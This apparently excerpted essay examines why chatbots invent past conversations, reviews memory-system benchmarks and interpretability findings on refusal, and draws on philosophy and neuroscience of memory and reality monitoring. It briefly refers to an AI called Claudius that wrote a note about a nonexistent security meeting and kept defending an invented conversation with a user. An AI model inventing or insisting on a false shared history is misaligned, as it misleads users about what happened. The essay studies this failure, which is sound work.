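People often talk to a chatbot as though it remembered earlier conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who began a chat by saying that their laptop had died during a previous conversation about physics. The model appeared to go along with this, responding, "Would you like to continue our conversation?"

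This reply is harmless, but it shows how an invention can start. The user's message presupposes an earlier conversation. When people write such messages to each other, that conversation usually happened, so the natural reply continues it. A model that predicts text well will tend to write the same reply even if the conversation never took place.

Now suppose the user asks where they and the model left off. A transcript about pendulums in the context window would make "pendulums" a very likely word and "magnets" an unlikely one. Without a transcript, the model can only rely on what people generally discuss in conversations about physics. Its answer may be just as fluent and specific as a retrieved one, because the model doesn't need a record to write fluently.

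Models do have another option, which is to say they don't know. Another model in the same logs told its user that each interaction was "stateless" and asked for the information again. Whether a model does this depends partly on its training. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers' tests encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and takes away *c* points for a wrong answer. A model whose guess has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

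p − c(1 − p)

so guessing pays whenever *p* is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, a model should guess only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. Most tests have no penalty, so even a very poor guess is worth making. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests will tend to get one that answers when it should abstain.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic observed part of this choice inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with a particular kind of content. Features associated with being unable to answer were active by default when someone asked a question. If the question was about someone the model knew, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppressed these default features and the model answered.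 If it was about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the default features stayed active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

The same failure can apparently happen without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The researchers suspect that the model recognised his name, which switched off the refusal, but had learned too little about his papers to answer correctly.

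A similar failure could produce an invented conversation. Nut allergies and physics homework are familiar topics, and if a familiar topic suppresses refusal the way a familiar name does, the model will describe a conversation it has no record of. This would resemble the human mistake of believing that something is familiar from real experience because it comes to mind easily. But Lindsey and colleagues tested questions about public figures, so the idea that the mechanism extends to a user's private past is still a guess.

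There is better evidence that the prompt matters. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) measured how often a model invents a personal history, such as having volunteered on a crisis line. These inventions are about the model's own supposed life, so no record could show them to be true. In a first experiment the rate was about zero, because the prompts didn't invite the model to talk about itself. When users described something they had lived through and asked the model to respond in kind, a reasoning model invented a past on roughly 40 per cent of turns. With plain assistant instructions the rate was 22 per cent, so role-playing can't be the whole explanation.

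Telling the model that it had no past reduced the rate of these claims from 39 per cent to 1 per cent, while an unrelated rule had no such effect. But this model never had to distinguish true memories from false ones, since every such claim was false. A chatbot with a memory store will sometimes be right when it says "as you told me", and an instruction never to say so would suppress true reports as well as invented ones.

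### Errors before the question

A memory store gives the model a record of past conversations to draw on. Usually another language model creates this record by reading each conversation and writing short notes. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this process in three stages: extracting facts from a conversation, updating them when they change, and answering questions from them. A test that marks only the final answers can't show which stage caused an error.

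Chen and colleagues invented 20 users with jobs, friends, tastes and health problems that changed over the years, and generated about 30,000 rounds of dialogue between them and an assistant. They marked nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should have stored by the end, and wrote 3,467 questions. After each session, they compared what the system had stored with the list of facts. A longer version adds unrelated material, such as mathematics problems, until each user's history reaches about a million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the answers and did the grading.

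The dialogues also contain traps, in which the assistant mentions something false about the user and the user neither confirms nor denies it. In one example, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph. One memory system stored the assistant's mistake about Mark as a fact about the user.

The first column below gives the share of genuine facts each system stored in full on the shorter version, and the second gives the share of these false details it stored.

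| System | Genuine facts stored | False details stored | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly or with invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 53% | 19% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 44% | 55% | 19% |
| Memobase | 15% | 19% | 35% | 30% |
| MemOS | 74% | 55% | 67% | 15% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 48% | 54% | 22% |

If the first two columns are treated as hit and false-alarm rates, Mem0's d' would be about zero, because it was as likely to store a false detail from the assistant as a genuine fact from the user. Only MemOS clearly did better, with a d' of about 0.5. These figures are rough because a genuine fact counts only if the system stored it completely, while a partly stored falsehood may still count against the system. MemOS also shares several authors with the benchmark.

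Results on the longer version show why resistance to falsehood is a poor measure by itself. Mem0 stored only 12 per cent of the false details, but also only 3 per cent of the genuine facts. MemOS stored 71 per cent of the false details and 82 per cent of the genuine facts.

The systems updated facts poorly, mostly because they missed changes. On the shorter version, they made between 5 and 62 per cent of the required updates correctly. Wrong updates were rare, at about 1 per cent or less, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a system can't update a fact it never stored. Spencer's results also suggest that later errors often begin with poor notes. In those tests, systems missed 24 per cent of questions about facts they had stored badly or not at all, against 1.6 per cent for facts they had stored cleanly. The same model judged both the notes and the answers, which may exaggerate the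 link.

A model can also write a note about something that never happened. *MemGuard* (2026) includes a procedure for tracing a false answer back to an entry in the store and checking whether anything in the original conversation supports it. Claudius's note about the security meeting would fail this check. A model that later read the note would report it faithfully, and a signal correctly identifying the notes as the source would not protect the model from the error.

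### Questions about things nobody said

The most direct way to measure invented interactions is to ask the model about something that never came up. *MemTrace* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of question. One asks for a fact the user never mentioned, such as the name of a brother who was never discussed. The other asserts something the record contradicts, such as that the user's sister loves peanuts.

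LongMemEval contains 30 items of this general kind, which a model should decline to answer. *GRAVITY* (2026) describes them as ordinary questions changed to include a false premise. Most of the strong models that Chanhnourack tested did well on them. Given the same selected sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro declined correctly on 29, Claude Opus 5 on 27 and 25 in its two runs, Grok 4.6 on 26 and 27 at its ordinary setting, GLM-5.3 on 26, and Kimi K3 on only 21.

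With only thirty questions, a score of 27 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 74 and 97 per cent. The scores also depend on the grader. GPT-4o accepted 27 of Opus's responses in the first run, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted only 20 of the same responses. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as declining. A second grading model had already objected to responses that corrected the false premise and then answered anyway. A reply such as "You haven't mentioned a brother, but your sister is allergic to nuts" might fail a strict test but be more useful than a bare refusal. Chanhnourack also tuned the memory product on these questions, so its overall scores may not carry over to new ones.

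Better retrieval did not visibly improve how well the model declined to answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, answered 428 of the 470 ordinary questions correctly when it received up to ten sessions, and 448 when it received the full package of up to 16 sessions and an index of the evidence. It declined correctly on 26 of the 30 items both times. DeepSeek was the best at declining but answered fewer ordinary questions correctly, at 407. It may have had a response bias toward declining, but its wrong answers to ordinary questions may not all have been refusals.

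Adding a memory store can make the problem worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 questions based on plausible but false memories. A language model graded how well each reply resisted the false memory, from 0 (went along with it entirely) to 100 (resisted it completely).

| Model | Without a memory store | With a store (four systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 22–27 |
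| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 14–17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37 | 17–27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 19–26 |

The two sets of scores can't be compared directly, because these models are older than most of Chanhnourack's, and one set is average grades while the other is percentages of questions. But every model in the table did worse with every memory system. If missing records were the whole problem, giving the models records should have helped.

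Hu and colleagues found that memory systems fetch entries even when the question is unrelated to them, and that models give the fetched text more than twice as much attention (a numerical weighting inside the model) as the user's question, after adjusting for length. A real memory of a trip to Spain may make a model more likely to accept a false one about Portugal, much as people more often claimed to have seen an imagined object when it resembled one they had seen. Another explanation is that a model with no stored memories can correctly reject every claim about a shared past, whereas a model with some real memories has to work out which claims they support.

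The most accurate memory system in Spencer's longer test had a related weakness, in that users had almost no warning when it was wrong. It got 132 of 972 answers wrong, giving definite false details in 124 and declining to answer in the other eight. A simpler system made 263 errors but declined to answer in 98 of them. The more accurate system still gave fewer false details overall, 124 against 165.

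### Right answers without a record

Tests of memory can also overstate how well a model remembers. Spencer cites an example from *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses research questions based on scientific papers and Wikipedia. To answer them, a model must find several facts in sequence and keep them until it needs them. Leading models scored between 0.70 and 0.85 without using the memory that the test was meant to measure, because they already knew much of the material from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text.

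Xu and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the people, organisations, methods, numbers and years in the questions, answers and documents with invented ones. They used the same substitutions throughout, so anyone who read the documents could still answer the questions. Without memory, scores fell to nearly zero. The questions still needed the same reasoning steps, so most of the earlier success must have come from knowing the real names and figures.

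The figure of 70 to 85 per cent therefore applies to research questions about the real world, not to guesses about what a user said last week. Spencer used invented users, and a model with no access to their histories got only 15 to 16 per cent of the questions right. Some of its correct answers may have been that there was nothing to report.

Even private facts can be easy to guess, so a model that answers that a guest is allergic to nuts may be right by luck. A tester can check whether the model used the guest's record by changing it. If the tester replaces "nuts" with "shellfish" in the record and the model still answers "nuts", it wasn't using the record.

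## The case that a source signal marks remembering

A reliable source signal could have stopped Claudius from reporting its conversation with Sarah, because the report wasn't based on any record. Such a signal may also be part of what makes something remembering. Several philosophers and neuroscientists think a person remembers something, or consciously remembers it, partly because the brain classifies what comes to mind as coming from the person's own past. None of them makes the whole argument for language models, but one can build it from their claims, starting with those about vision.

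### Perceptual reality monitoring

Neurons that normally respond to faces sometimes fire when no face is there. The activity may be random noise, or the person may be expecting a face or keeping one in mind. Michel argues in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* that the brain needs some way to stop such activity from producing the belief that a face is present. The theory comes from the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who proposes a mechanism called the *discriminator* that classifies sensory activity as reflecting the world, the person's own imagination or noise.

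The brain could avoid the problem by using separate systems for seeing and imagining, but that would be wasteful. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) gives the example of someone who imagines turning a couch to find out whether it will fit through the front door. The answer will be right only if the imagined couch behaves like a real one, so a separate system for imagining would have to duplicate everything the visual system has learned about how objects move. Reusing the visual system avoids this duplication, but then the same activity can come from a real couch or an imagined one. Language models have a version of this problem, since they produce retrieved and invented sentences in the same way.

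In Michel's version of the theory, the discriminator produces a pointer to the visual system's representation, rather than a copy of it, and adds a judgment about that representation. In computer science, a pointer is a symbol that gives the address of stored information. If the representation of a red dot is at address 101, the discriminator's output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". This output is a higher-order representation because it is about one of the brain's own states.

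Michel then uses this output to explain consciousness. If the visual system registers the dot but the discriminator doesn't pass on a pointer, the person doesn't consciously see the dot, though it may still affect what they do. If the discriminator classifies the activity as reflecting the world, the person consciously sees the dot and has a strong urge to believe it is there. The urge remains even if they learn there is no dot. Michel thinks this is also why nobody can reason away a headache.

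The theory can explain some odd facts about vision. People with *blindsight*, which follows damage to the primary visual cortex, can respond to objects they say they can't see. The damage reduces activity in the visual system, and a discriminator still calibrated to the old level of noise would reject real signals as too weak. People with healthy sight also stop seeing an image if a device keeps it on the same spot of the retina as the eye moves. Outside objects rarely move with the eye, so the discriminator would tend to reject the signal. Researchers knew about both effects long before Lau proposed his theory, so the effects are weaker evidence for it than a successful new prediction would be.

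Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, suggests how a brain might learn to do this. He borrows from a method of training AI systems in which two networks compete. A generator produces imitations of real data, and a discriminator tries to tell the imitations from the real thing. Suppose that real and imitated samples are equally common, and that a particular pattern has probability *r* among the real samples and *s* among the imitations. The best estimate of the probability that the pattern is real is then

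r / (r + s)

If the generator becomes perfect, *r* equals *s* for every pattern, and the discriminator can only guess.

Gershman proposes that the visual system acts as the generator, and that people experience as real whatever the discriminator accepts. In one of his examples, people are sure that bathroom wallpaper continues behind their heads, but they experience seeing only the part in front of them, including at the edge of vision, where their eyes pick up little detail. How real something seems is therefore different from how certain a person is that it exists.

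If a chatbot has learned to write exactly the kind of thing a user might have said, the wording of an invented memory won't show that it was invented. A useful source signal would have to depend on something other than how plausible the memory sounds.

### Mistaking an imagined pattern for a real one

It is hard to test whether people confuse seeing with imagining, because participants who know that real pictures may appear start looking for them. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, solved this by giving each person only one trial with a real picture. Participants looked at flickering visual noise on their own computers and imagined a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, tilted to the left or right. They rated the vividness of the imagined grating from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, a faint real grating gradually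 appeared in the noise. For some people it had the tilt they were imagining, and for others the opposite tilt. Participants rated their imagery again, then said whether they thought there had really been a grating on the screen.

Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models. In each, *X* is the strength of the signal from the screen, *V* is the strength of the imagined signal, and α is a weight. A person calls the grating real if the evidence *P* exceeds a fixed threshold.

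| Model | Evidence | Prediction when the imagined and real gratings match |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | P = X | Imagining makes no difference |
| Suppression | P = αX − V | People call the grating real less often |
| Mixed sources | P = αX + V | People call the grating real more often, and those who do report more vivid imagery |

The suppression model is based on a 1910 experiment in which Mary Perky projected faint pictures onto a wall while people imagined the same objects there. All of the participants mistook the pictures for their own mental images.

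The results from 272 people fitted the mixed model. When the tilts matched, 41 per cent said the grating was real, compared with 25 per cent when they didn't. In the matching group, people who called the grating real had given their imagery an average rating of 3.12, while those who called it imagined had given theirs 2.16. The researchers had excluded 36 people who reported a grating with the wrong tilt. In the other group, the wrong tilt was the one they were imagining. Including those people would have narrowed the gap between the groups, but mistaking the imagined grating for a real one also fits the mixed model.

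Some participants might have rated the vividness of the real grating by mistake, so the 339 people in a second experiment were shown no grating. Those who wrongly reported one still rated their imagery as more vivid than those who didn't (2.8 against 2.29), and they had also reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials. In the first experiment, by contrast, people with more vivid imagery on earlier trials were more likely to mistake a real matching grating for an imagined one. Vivid imagery seems to make it harder to set a threshold that avoids both errors.

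The vividness ratings were useful because hits and false alarms alone can't separate the mixed model from a change in response bias. If imagining adds the same amount to the evidence on every trial, both rates rise while d' stays the same. The same happens if a person doesn't imagine anything and just lowers their threshold.

In three experiments, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) found that people were more likely to report a grating while imagining the same one (*Mistaking imagination for reality*). This result alone did not show whether imagining changed what people experienced or only how they answered. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) later concluded that the mistakes arise in perception (*Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*). People could not use their confidence to identify individual mistakes, although some realised by the end that they had been making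 them.

Brain scans offer some support for a mechanism that monitors the mixed signal. Dijkstra and Fleming reanalysed scans of 35 people and found that activity in the same frontal regions varied with both the vividness of imagined pictures and the visibility of real ones. A classifier trained to identify vividness from these regions could also identify visibility, but its accuracy was only slightly better than chance, at 52 to 53 per cent.

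A 2025 study in *Neuron*, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, tested the idea more directly. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, people in a scanner imagined striped patterns while deciding whether a faint pattern was really on the screen. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region near the temples, predicted whether they would call a pattern real, even when they had only imagined it. The study's abstract reports that this activity reflected the combined strength of seeing and imagining, and interacted with a frontal network that encoded the yes-or-no judgement. The researchers think that the anterior insula, a region deeper in the brain, compares the combined signal with a threshold. They have not yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more real, so the evidence is still correlational.

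These studies are good evidence that people judge reality partly by the strength of a mixed signal. They don't test Lau's further claim that this judgement makes an experience conscious, because people were presumably conscious of the grating whether they called it real or imagined. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) explain in *How does your brain know what's real?* that Lau's theory requires a dedicated signal for reality, whereas a rival higher-order theory uses vividness as the main cue. They are developing a way to look for a dedicated signal in brain scans and have identified regions where it might be.

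### From seeing to remembering

LeDoux and Lau (2020), in *Seeing consciousness through the lens of memory*, argue that everyday conscious experience can't be understood separately from memory. They build on a three-part model that goes back to the psychologist Endel Tulving, who distinguished memory for skills, for facts and for events a person has lived through, and linked each to a kind of consciousness. He called the third kind *autonoetic* consciousness, the awareness of oneself as the person to whom the event happened. LeDoux and Lau apply the model to experiences as simple as seeing an apple's colour and as complex as feeling fear. A summary of their essay, on a list of articles from the journal's *My Word* series, contains the stronger claim that every conscious experience involves memory and meta-representation, another name for higher-order representation.

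This links memory and consciousness in the wrong direction for the argument. Even if every conscious experience involves memory, some memories may not involve a higher-order judgement. A person may need memory to recognise an apple as red, yet still be able to remember their last holiday without classifying that memory in any way.

The philosopher Jérôme Dokic divides the experience of recollection into two tiers in *Feeling the Past* (2014). The first is a memory about a past event, which could be just information. The second is a feeling that this information comes first-hand from one's own experience. A man who remembers his sister telling him over the phone about her allergy has information about the call, and he also feels that he took part in it. Dokic calls the feeling metacognitive because it is about the memory rather than the call. Since the two tiers are separate, a person could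 have either without the other.

The psychologist Josef Perner argues that remembering an event as something one experienced requires representing one's knowledge as coming from that experience: "I know this because I saw it." A young child might know what is in a box without understanding that they know because they looked inside. In 1995, Perner and Ted Ruffman tested children aged about three to six. Those who better understood that seeing leads to knowing recalled more pictures without prompts, even after the researchers controlled for verbal ability and for how many pictures the children recalled with prompts.

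In a later experiment, Perner and his colleagues had children put picture cards in a box, either looking at them or blindfolded. The blindfolded children found out from a video what had been on the cards. Children's understanding of where knowledge comes from correlated mainly with how well they recalled pictures they had seen while putting the cards in the box. This fits Perner's theory, but the correlation doesn't show that the understanding produces the memory. Recalling more pictures also doesn't prove that a child relives seeing them.

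In *Why do we remember?*, Johannes Mahr and Gergely Csibra (2018) describe episodic memory as the attitude of treating a simulation of an event as grounded in one's own experience. They think people have this capacity largely because they need to justify claims about the past to each other. Suppose the sister now denies having mentioned nuts. If her brother remembers the call, he can insist that she told him. If he only heard about the allergy from a cousin, he would do better to ask the cousin. Mahr and Csibra think the function of autonoetic consciousness is to let him know whether he is entitled to insist.

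Mahr and Csibra's theory is the easiest to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot also has to decide whether to insist, give way or say that it has no record. Claudius, which kept defending an invented conversation, would have benefited from this ability. But their account of what the ability is for could be right even if a chatbot that had it remembered nothing in the human sense.

### The argument for language models

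Put together in their strongest form, these views give the following argument:

1. What a mental state is about doesn't determine whether it is a memory. A person can remember or imagine the same phone call.
2. In present perception, a higher-order mechanism judges where sensory activity comes from, and its verdict makes the difference between seeing something consciously and merely registering it.
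3. *The step from the present to the past:* in the same way, a higher-order verdict that some content comes from one's own past makes the difference between remembering an event and merely having information about it.
4. What matters about this verdict is the job it does, so a machine with a state that does the same job has what matters for remembering.
5. A language model could have a source signal that does this job. It would classify content as retrieved or generated, and the model would use it to decide what to claim about past interactions.
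6. Therefore, a language model that correctly reports a past interaction, with such a signal classifying the content as retrieved, remembers that interaction.

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. Lau's discriminator judges whether activity reflects the world *right now*, and even an accurate memory doesn't. Accordingly, the review *Perceptual reality monitoring* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) groups episodic memory with mental imagery, because both come from inside and people correctly experience them that way. It also distinguishes judging an experience in the moment from judging a memory after the fact. Whether the man remembers his sister's call or only imagines it, the discriminator should give the same verdict, "internally generated". To tell the two apart, his brain must also judge that the call happened to him in the past.

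Supporters of this view can reply that the brain probably uses related mechanisms for both judgments. People rely on detail and signs of mental effort in both cases, as the source-monitoring framework predicts for memory, and their brains may also reuse the same regions. In a 2006 study by Elizabeth Kensinger and Daniel Schacter, *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task*, 16 people read the names of objects and imagined them, and then saw photographs of half of them. Later, activity in visual regions including the fusiform gyrus was associated with judging that they had seen an object's photograph. Dijkstra and her colleagues later found their reality signal in the fusiform gyrus. But a more detailed visual memory should produce more visual activity whether or not the brain uses that activity to judge the memory's source.

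Some memories resemble Michel's stubborn perceptions. In 2010 Giuliana Mazzoni, Alan Scoboria and Lucy Harvey reported that about a fifth of the people they surveyed had at least one vivid memory of an event that they no longer believed had happened. For example, a relative may have convinced them that it happened to a brother or sister. The memory still felt like a memory after they stopped believing it, much as a visual illusion persists after someone has measured the lines. This supports Dokic's idea that the feeling of remembering is separate from belief. The feeling can also accompany an event that never happened to the person, so it can't be enough for remembering on its own.

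Other premises have problems too. Many researchers reject premise 2 because they favour other theories of consciousness, and premise 4 assumes *functionalism*, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Critics of premise 5 can object that a simple provenance tag would satisfy it. But defenders of these premises have at least argued for them in detail, whereas premise 3 applies a theory about seeing to remembering, and its best evidence concerns gratings on a screen.

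### What consciousness researchers look for in AI

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) draws on several theories of consciousness to list 14 properties to look for in AI systems. Four come from higher-order theories, mainly Lau's. One of these is metacognitive monitoring that can distinguish reliable perceptual representations from noise. Another is that the system has general beliefs that guide its actions and a strong disposition to update them based on that monitoring. A system that monitored its perceptions accurately would therefore still fail this requirement if the results didn't affect its beliefs.

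Their 2025 follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, keeps the monitoring requirement. It presents such properties as reasons to raise or lower one's estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious. Finding one would not settle the matter, because its weight depends on how credible the theory behind it is.

A signal that separates retrieved from generated content might still fail the monitoring requirement. Knowing whether a statement was retrieved or generated doesn't settle whether to trust it, since retrieved content can be false, like Claudius's note about the security meeting, and generated content can be true. It is also unclear whether the text in a context window counts as perception. Treating it as the model's counterpart to sight would make the requirement easier to apply, but that comparison needs a separate argument.

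Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Sentience*, describe more concretely what a system like Lau's might involve. Lau is one of the authors. They define *functional sentience* as the ability to process sensory signals that are both assertoric and qualitative:

- An *assertoric* signal presents itself as showing how the world is, and the system can't simply ignore it when other evidence disagrees. People who know that two lines are the same length may still see one as longer.
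- A *qualitative* signal has a place among other signals that are more or less similar to it, as red looks closer to pink than to blue. The system must have this information about its own signals, and not only know what people say about colours.

They suggest building the first property with a second network that monitors the first network and attaches an *epistemic tag*, an estimate of how likely a representation is to be true. Developers could train this second network by comparing one sense with another, or by having it predict the first network's next state and rate representations it fails to predict as less likely to be true. A provenance tag doesn't include an estimate of truth.

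A tag like this can easily have no effect, as Demin and colleagues' simplest formula for using it shows. The system multiplies the score of each interpretation of a signal by the signal's tag and picks the highest result. Suppose "nuts" scores 0.6 and "shellfish" scores 0.4. A tag of 0.5 turns these into 0.3 and 0.2, and "nuts" still wins, as it would with any other positive tag. For the tag to change the outcome, it would have to differ between interpretations, or the system would have to compare the result with something the tag doesn't multiply, such as an existing belief. Demin and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, but a tag that never affects what a system does isn't a source signal as defined earlier.

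On this account, a signal that only classified content as retrieved or generated would be a poor candidate for sentience. It would have just two values, too few for anything like the range of similarities among colours. In the experiments on invented personal histories, an instruction easily suppressed a model's claims to have a past, so the signal might not be stubborn either. But the instruction may have changed only what the model said and not its internal state. To find out, researchers would have to measure the signal as well as the replies.

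Demin and colleagues discuss present sensations and do not extend their definition to memory. But their definition shows what premise 5 would require if we took the comparison with perception seriously. The model would need a signal that persistently affected its beliefs and concerned its own states, so an accurate label alone would not be enough.

### The patient who did not own his memories

*Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) describes a patient, R.B., who suffered a brain injury when a car hit him on his bicycle. Afterwards he could still recall events from before the accident, including where and when they had happened. He could picture a childhood scene at the beach with his family, for instance, but he said it didn't feel like his own memory and compared it to looking at a photograph of someone else's holiday. He never seriously doubted that the events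 were part of his life. Over the following months, the feeling that the memories were his gradually came back.

R.B.'s case challenges the view that remembering requires this feeling. He had information about his past that came from his own experience, he could bring scenes to mind in detail, and he correctly believed they had happened to him. Most people would say he remembered the beach, even though something was missing from the experience. If they are right, premise 3 is false as it stands.

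A defender of the argument can use Dokic's two tiers to reply that R.B. had the first tier without the second. He knew about the beach much as he might have known about it from a family album, only in more detail. He lacked full recollection, and he noticed this himself. When the feeling returned, his relation to the memories apparently changed while their content stayed the same, as the two-tiered account would predict. Klein later took a stronger position in *What memory is* (2015), arguing that memory is a way of experiencing content, which requires a direct feeling of being reacquainted with one's past. On that view, what R.B. had before the feeling returned was not memory.

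Klein's position preserves the premise, but it would mean that people who accurately describe their own past without the right feeling aren't remembering, which is hard to accept. Dokic's more modest reply is easier to accept, and it gets some support from the patients with parietal damage who could identify sources without the usual experience of remembering. R.B.'s case should carry limited weight because it depends on one man's descriptions of an experience nobody else could check.

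The reply also creates a problem for the argument about models. R.B. could judge correctly that his memories came from his past, but he lacked the feeling. A source signal that only helped a model judge correctly would give it what R.B. already had. Defenders could answer that R.B. worked out the source from what the scenes contained, such as his own family, whereas a model's signal would classify content directly. That difference is real, but a signal could classify content directly without involving any feeling. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming make a similar distinction for perception. In a lucid dream, a person knows that nothing around them is real and yet experiences it as real, so the brain may compute the belief and the experience separately. Defenders can use R.B. to support their case only if they show that a model's signal is more like the experience than the belief.

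### Three conclusions

The argument could support any of three claims about a model that has a reliable source signal.

The boldest conclusion is that the signal separates a model that remembers from one that only has information about the past. This requires a version of premise 3 as strong as Klein's, which the case of R.B. makes hard to accept. It also conflicts with philosophical theories that explain remembering by where a memory came from or how reliably the process behind it works, without requiring any feeling or judgment about the source.

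A second claim is that the signal marks *conscious* remembering. R.B. fits this claim well, since he could have remembered the beach without consciously reliving it as his own. LeDoux and Lau's views also lend it some support, as do Dokic's. But the claim applies to a language model only if the model's signal does the same job as the human feeling and doing that job is enough for consciousness. A critic who thinks consciousness requires a living body, for example, could accept everything Dokic says about people and still deny that the signal marks conscious remembering in models.

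The third claim is that the signal is only evidence. It can show that a statement probably depends on a record, but it doesn't make the statement a memory. This evidence matters to anyone who thinks that remembering requires such dependence. Its strength depends on the signal's accuracy and on how common invented statements are. Suppose a signal marks 84 per cent of retrieved statements as retrieved, and also 16 per cent of generated ones. If half of a chatbot's statements about the past are retrieved, a marked statement has an 84 per cent chance of being retrieved. If only a tenth are retrieved, the chance is 37 per cent.

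Researchers can test this last claim without settling what consciousness is, because they can control which statements have a supporting record. The same measurements are only indirect evidence about remembering, and even weaker evidence about conscious remembering, since a system could sort its statements perfectly without experiencing anything.

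## The case that causal history or reliability makes a memory

Two philosophical theories define remembering without monitoring. On the *causal theory*, a person remembers an event if their present account of it comes in the right way from their own experience of it. On the *simulation theory*, they remember it if they imagine it by a process that tends to get the past right. If either is correct, someone can remember without judging where the content came from. On the rival *monitoring view*, remembering includes a higher-order judgment about that source.

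### The causal theory

Martin and Deutscher (1966), in *Remembering*, gave the causal theory its standard form. They argued that someone remembers a thing if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The person now represents it, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. If it was public, like a car accident, the person observed it. If it was private, like an itch, it was theirs.
3. The person's past experience of it was operative in producing a state, or a series of states, that was finally operative in producing the present representation.

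An *operative* cause is one that actually produces a result, even if something else would have produced the same result without it. If a chatbot answers "nuts" because it has a note about a nut allergy, the note is an operative cause, even though the chatbot might have guessed "nuts" anyway.

Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, use an example to show why the causal condition matters. Roger goes to a magic show and later has an accident that erases all memory of his past and leaves him prone to confabulating. One of his made-up stories happens to match the show in every detail. He saw the show and now describes it correctly, but he clearly doesn't remember it.

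Some causal links are also of the wrong kind. Suppose Roger told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane tells him about it afterwards. Roger's visit helped cause what he now says, because Lane would otherwise have had nothing to pass on. But Roger has *relearned* about the show. For him to remember it, the causal link would have to run through a *memory trace*, a state that the experience left in him and that supplies content to his later account. Even with extensive prompting from Lane, Roger could still be remembering, as long as a trace from the show also contributed to his account.

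### The painter

Martin and Deutscher use their best-known example to argue that a person can remember something without believing that he remembers it. Someone asks a painter to paint an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard, with a house of a particular shape and colour and people in particular clothes, and sincerely believes that he is making it all up. His parents recognise it as a farm he saw once as a child. The match is too detailed for coincidence, so Martin and Deutscher conclude that the painter is remembering the farm, which would make this a case of cryptomnesia.

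If the painter's parents are right that he remembers the scene, a correct source signal isn't necessary for remembering, since he believes he invented it. A defender of the monitoring view could suggest that some part of his brain did register where the scene came from, but he didn't notice. But his parents would have just as much reason to say that he remembers if nothing in his brain had registered the source, because their reasons are the childhood visit and the match with the painting.

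The painter could remember the farmyard without remembering that he saw it. Some will deny that he remembers, because he doesn't believe that the farm existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes an *epistemic theory*, on which anyone who remembers that something is so must know it, and therefore believe it. But this theory is about remembering *that* something is the case, so it allows him to remember the farmyard itself.

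Remembering may not require knowledge. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, imagines that Jill has learned that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. As a joke, her friends show her plausible evidence that it was 1964. Jill still believes it was 1963, but she no longer has enough justification to know it, since she can't rule out what her friends told her. Bernecker thinks she still remembers. This doesn't settle the painter's case, because Jill believes what she remembers and the painter doesn't, so someone could still hold that he is only using a memory. The example gives good reason to doubt that remembering requires a correct verdict about source, but it relies on a judgement about how to use the word "remember".

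### Whether a record can be a memory trace

Applying the causal theory to a chatbot requires some counterpart to experience. Suppose that processing the user's message on Tuesday counts as observing it. We must then ask whether the stored text is a memory trace or something more like a diary, from which the model relearns what happened.

Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, discuss two of Martin and Deutscher's examples. In one, a student who can't remember a chemistry book burns the formulae into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the exam. He doesn't remember the book, even though the marks are part of his body, because he can reproduce only what they supply. In the other, creatures receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing without it. They do remember, although the box is outside their bodies, and they use it to remember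 rather than consulting it for answers. Sutton and Windhorst compare the box to a notebook that someone with early Alzheimer's uses automatically, without first consulting it and then interpreting what is written there.

A chatbot resembles the student if software pastes "sister: nut allergy" into its context window, since it can report no more about the conversation than the note contains. If a second model wrote the note, the chatbot is also a little like Roger listening to Lane. A full transcript is a better candidate for a trace, because it contains further details that the model can retrieve. But the comparison with the metal box holds only if the model uses the transcript as the creatures use the box, which depends on what happens inside the model.

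If a developer trained Tuesday's conversation into the weights instead, the trace would be hard to pick out, because the same weights also carry the effects of a vast amount of other text. Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory* discusses a similar objection about people, that several experiences can shape a single trace. This makes it hard to say which experience a memory comes from, and the causal theory requires an answer.

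### The simulation theory

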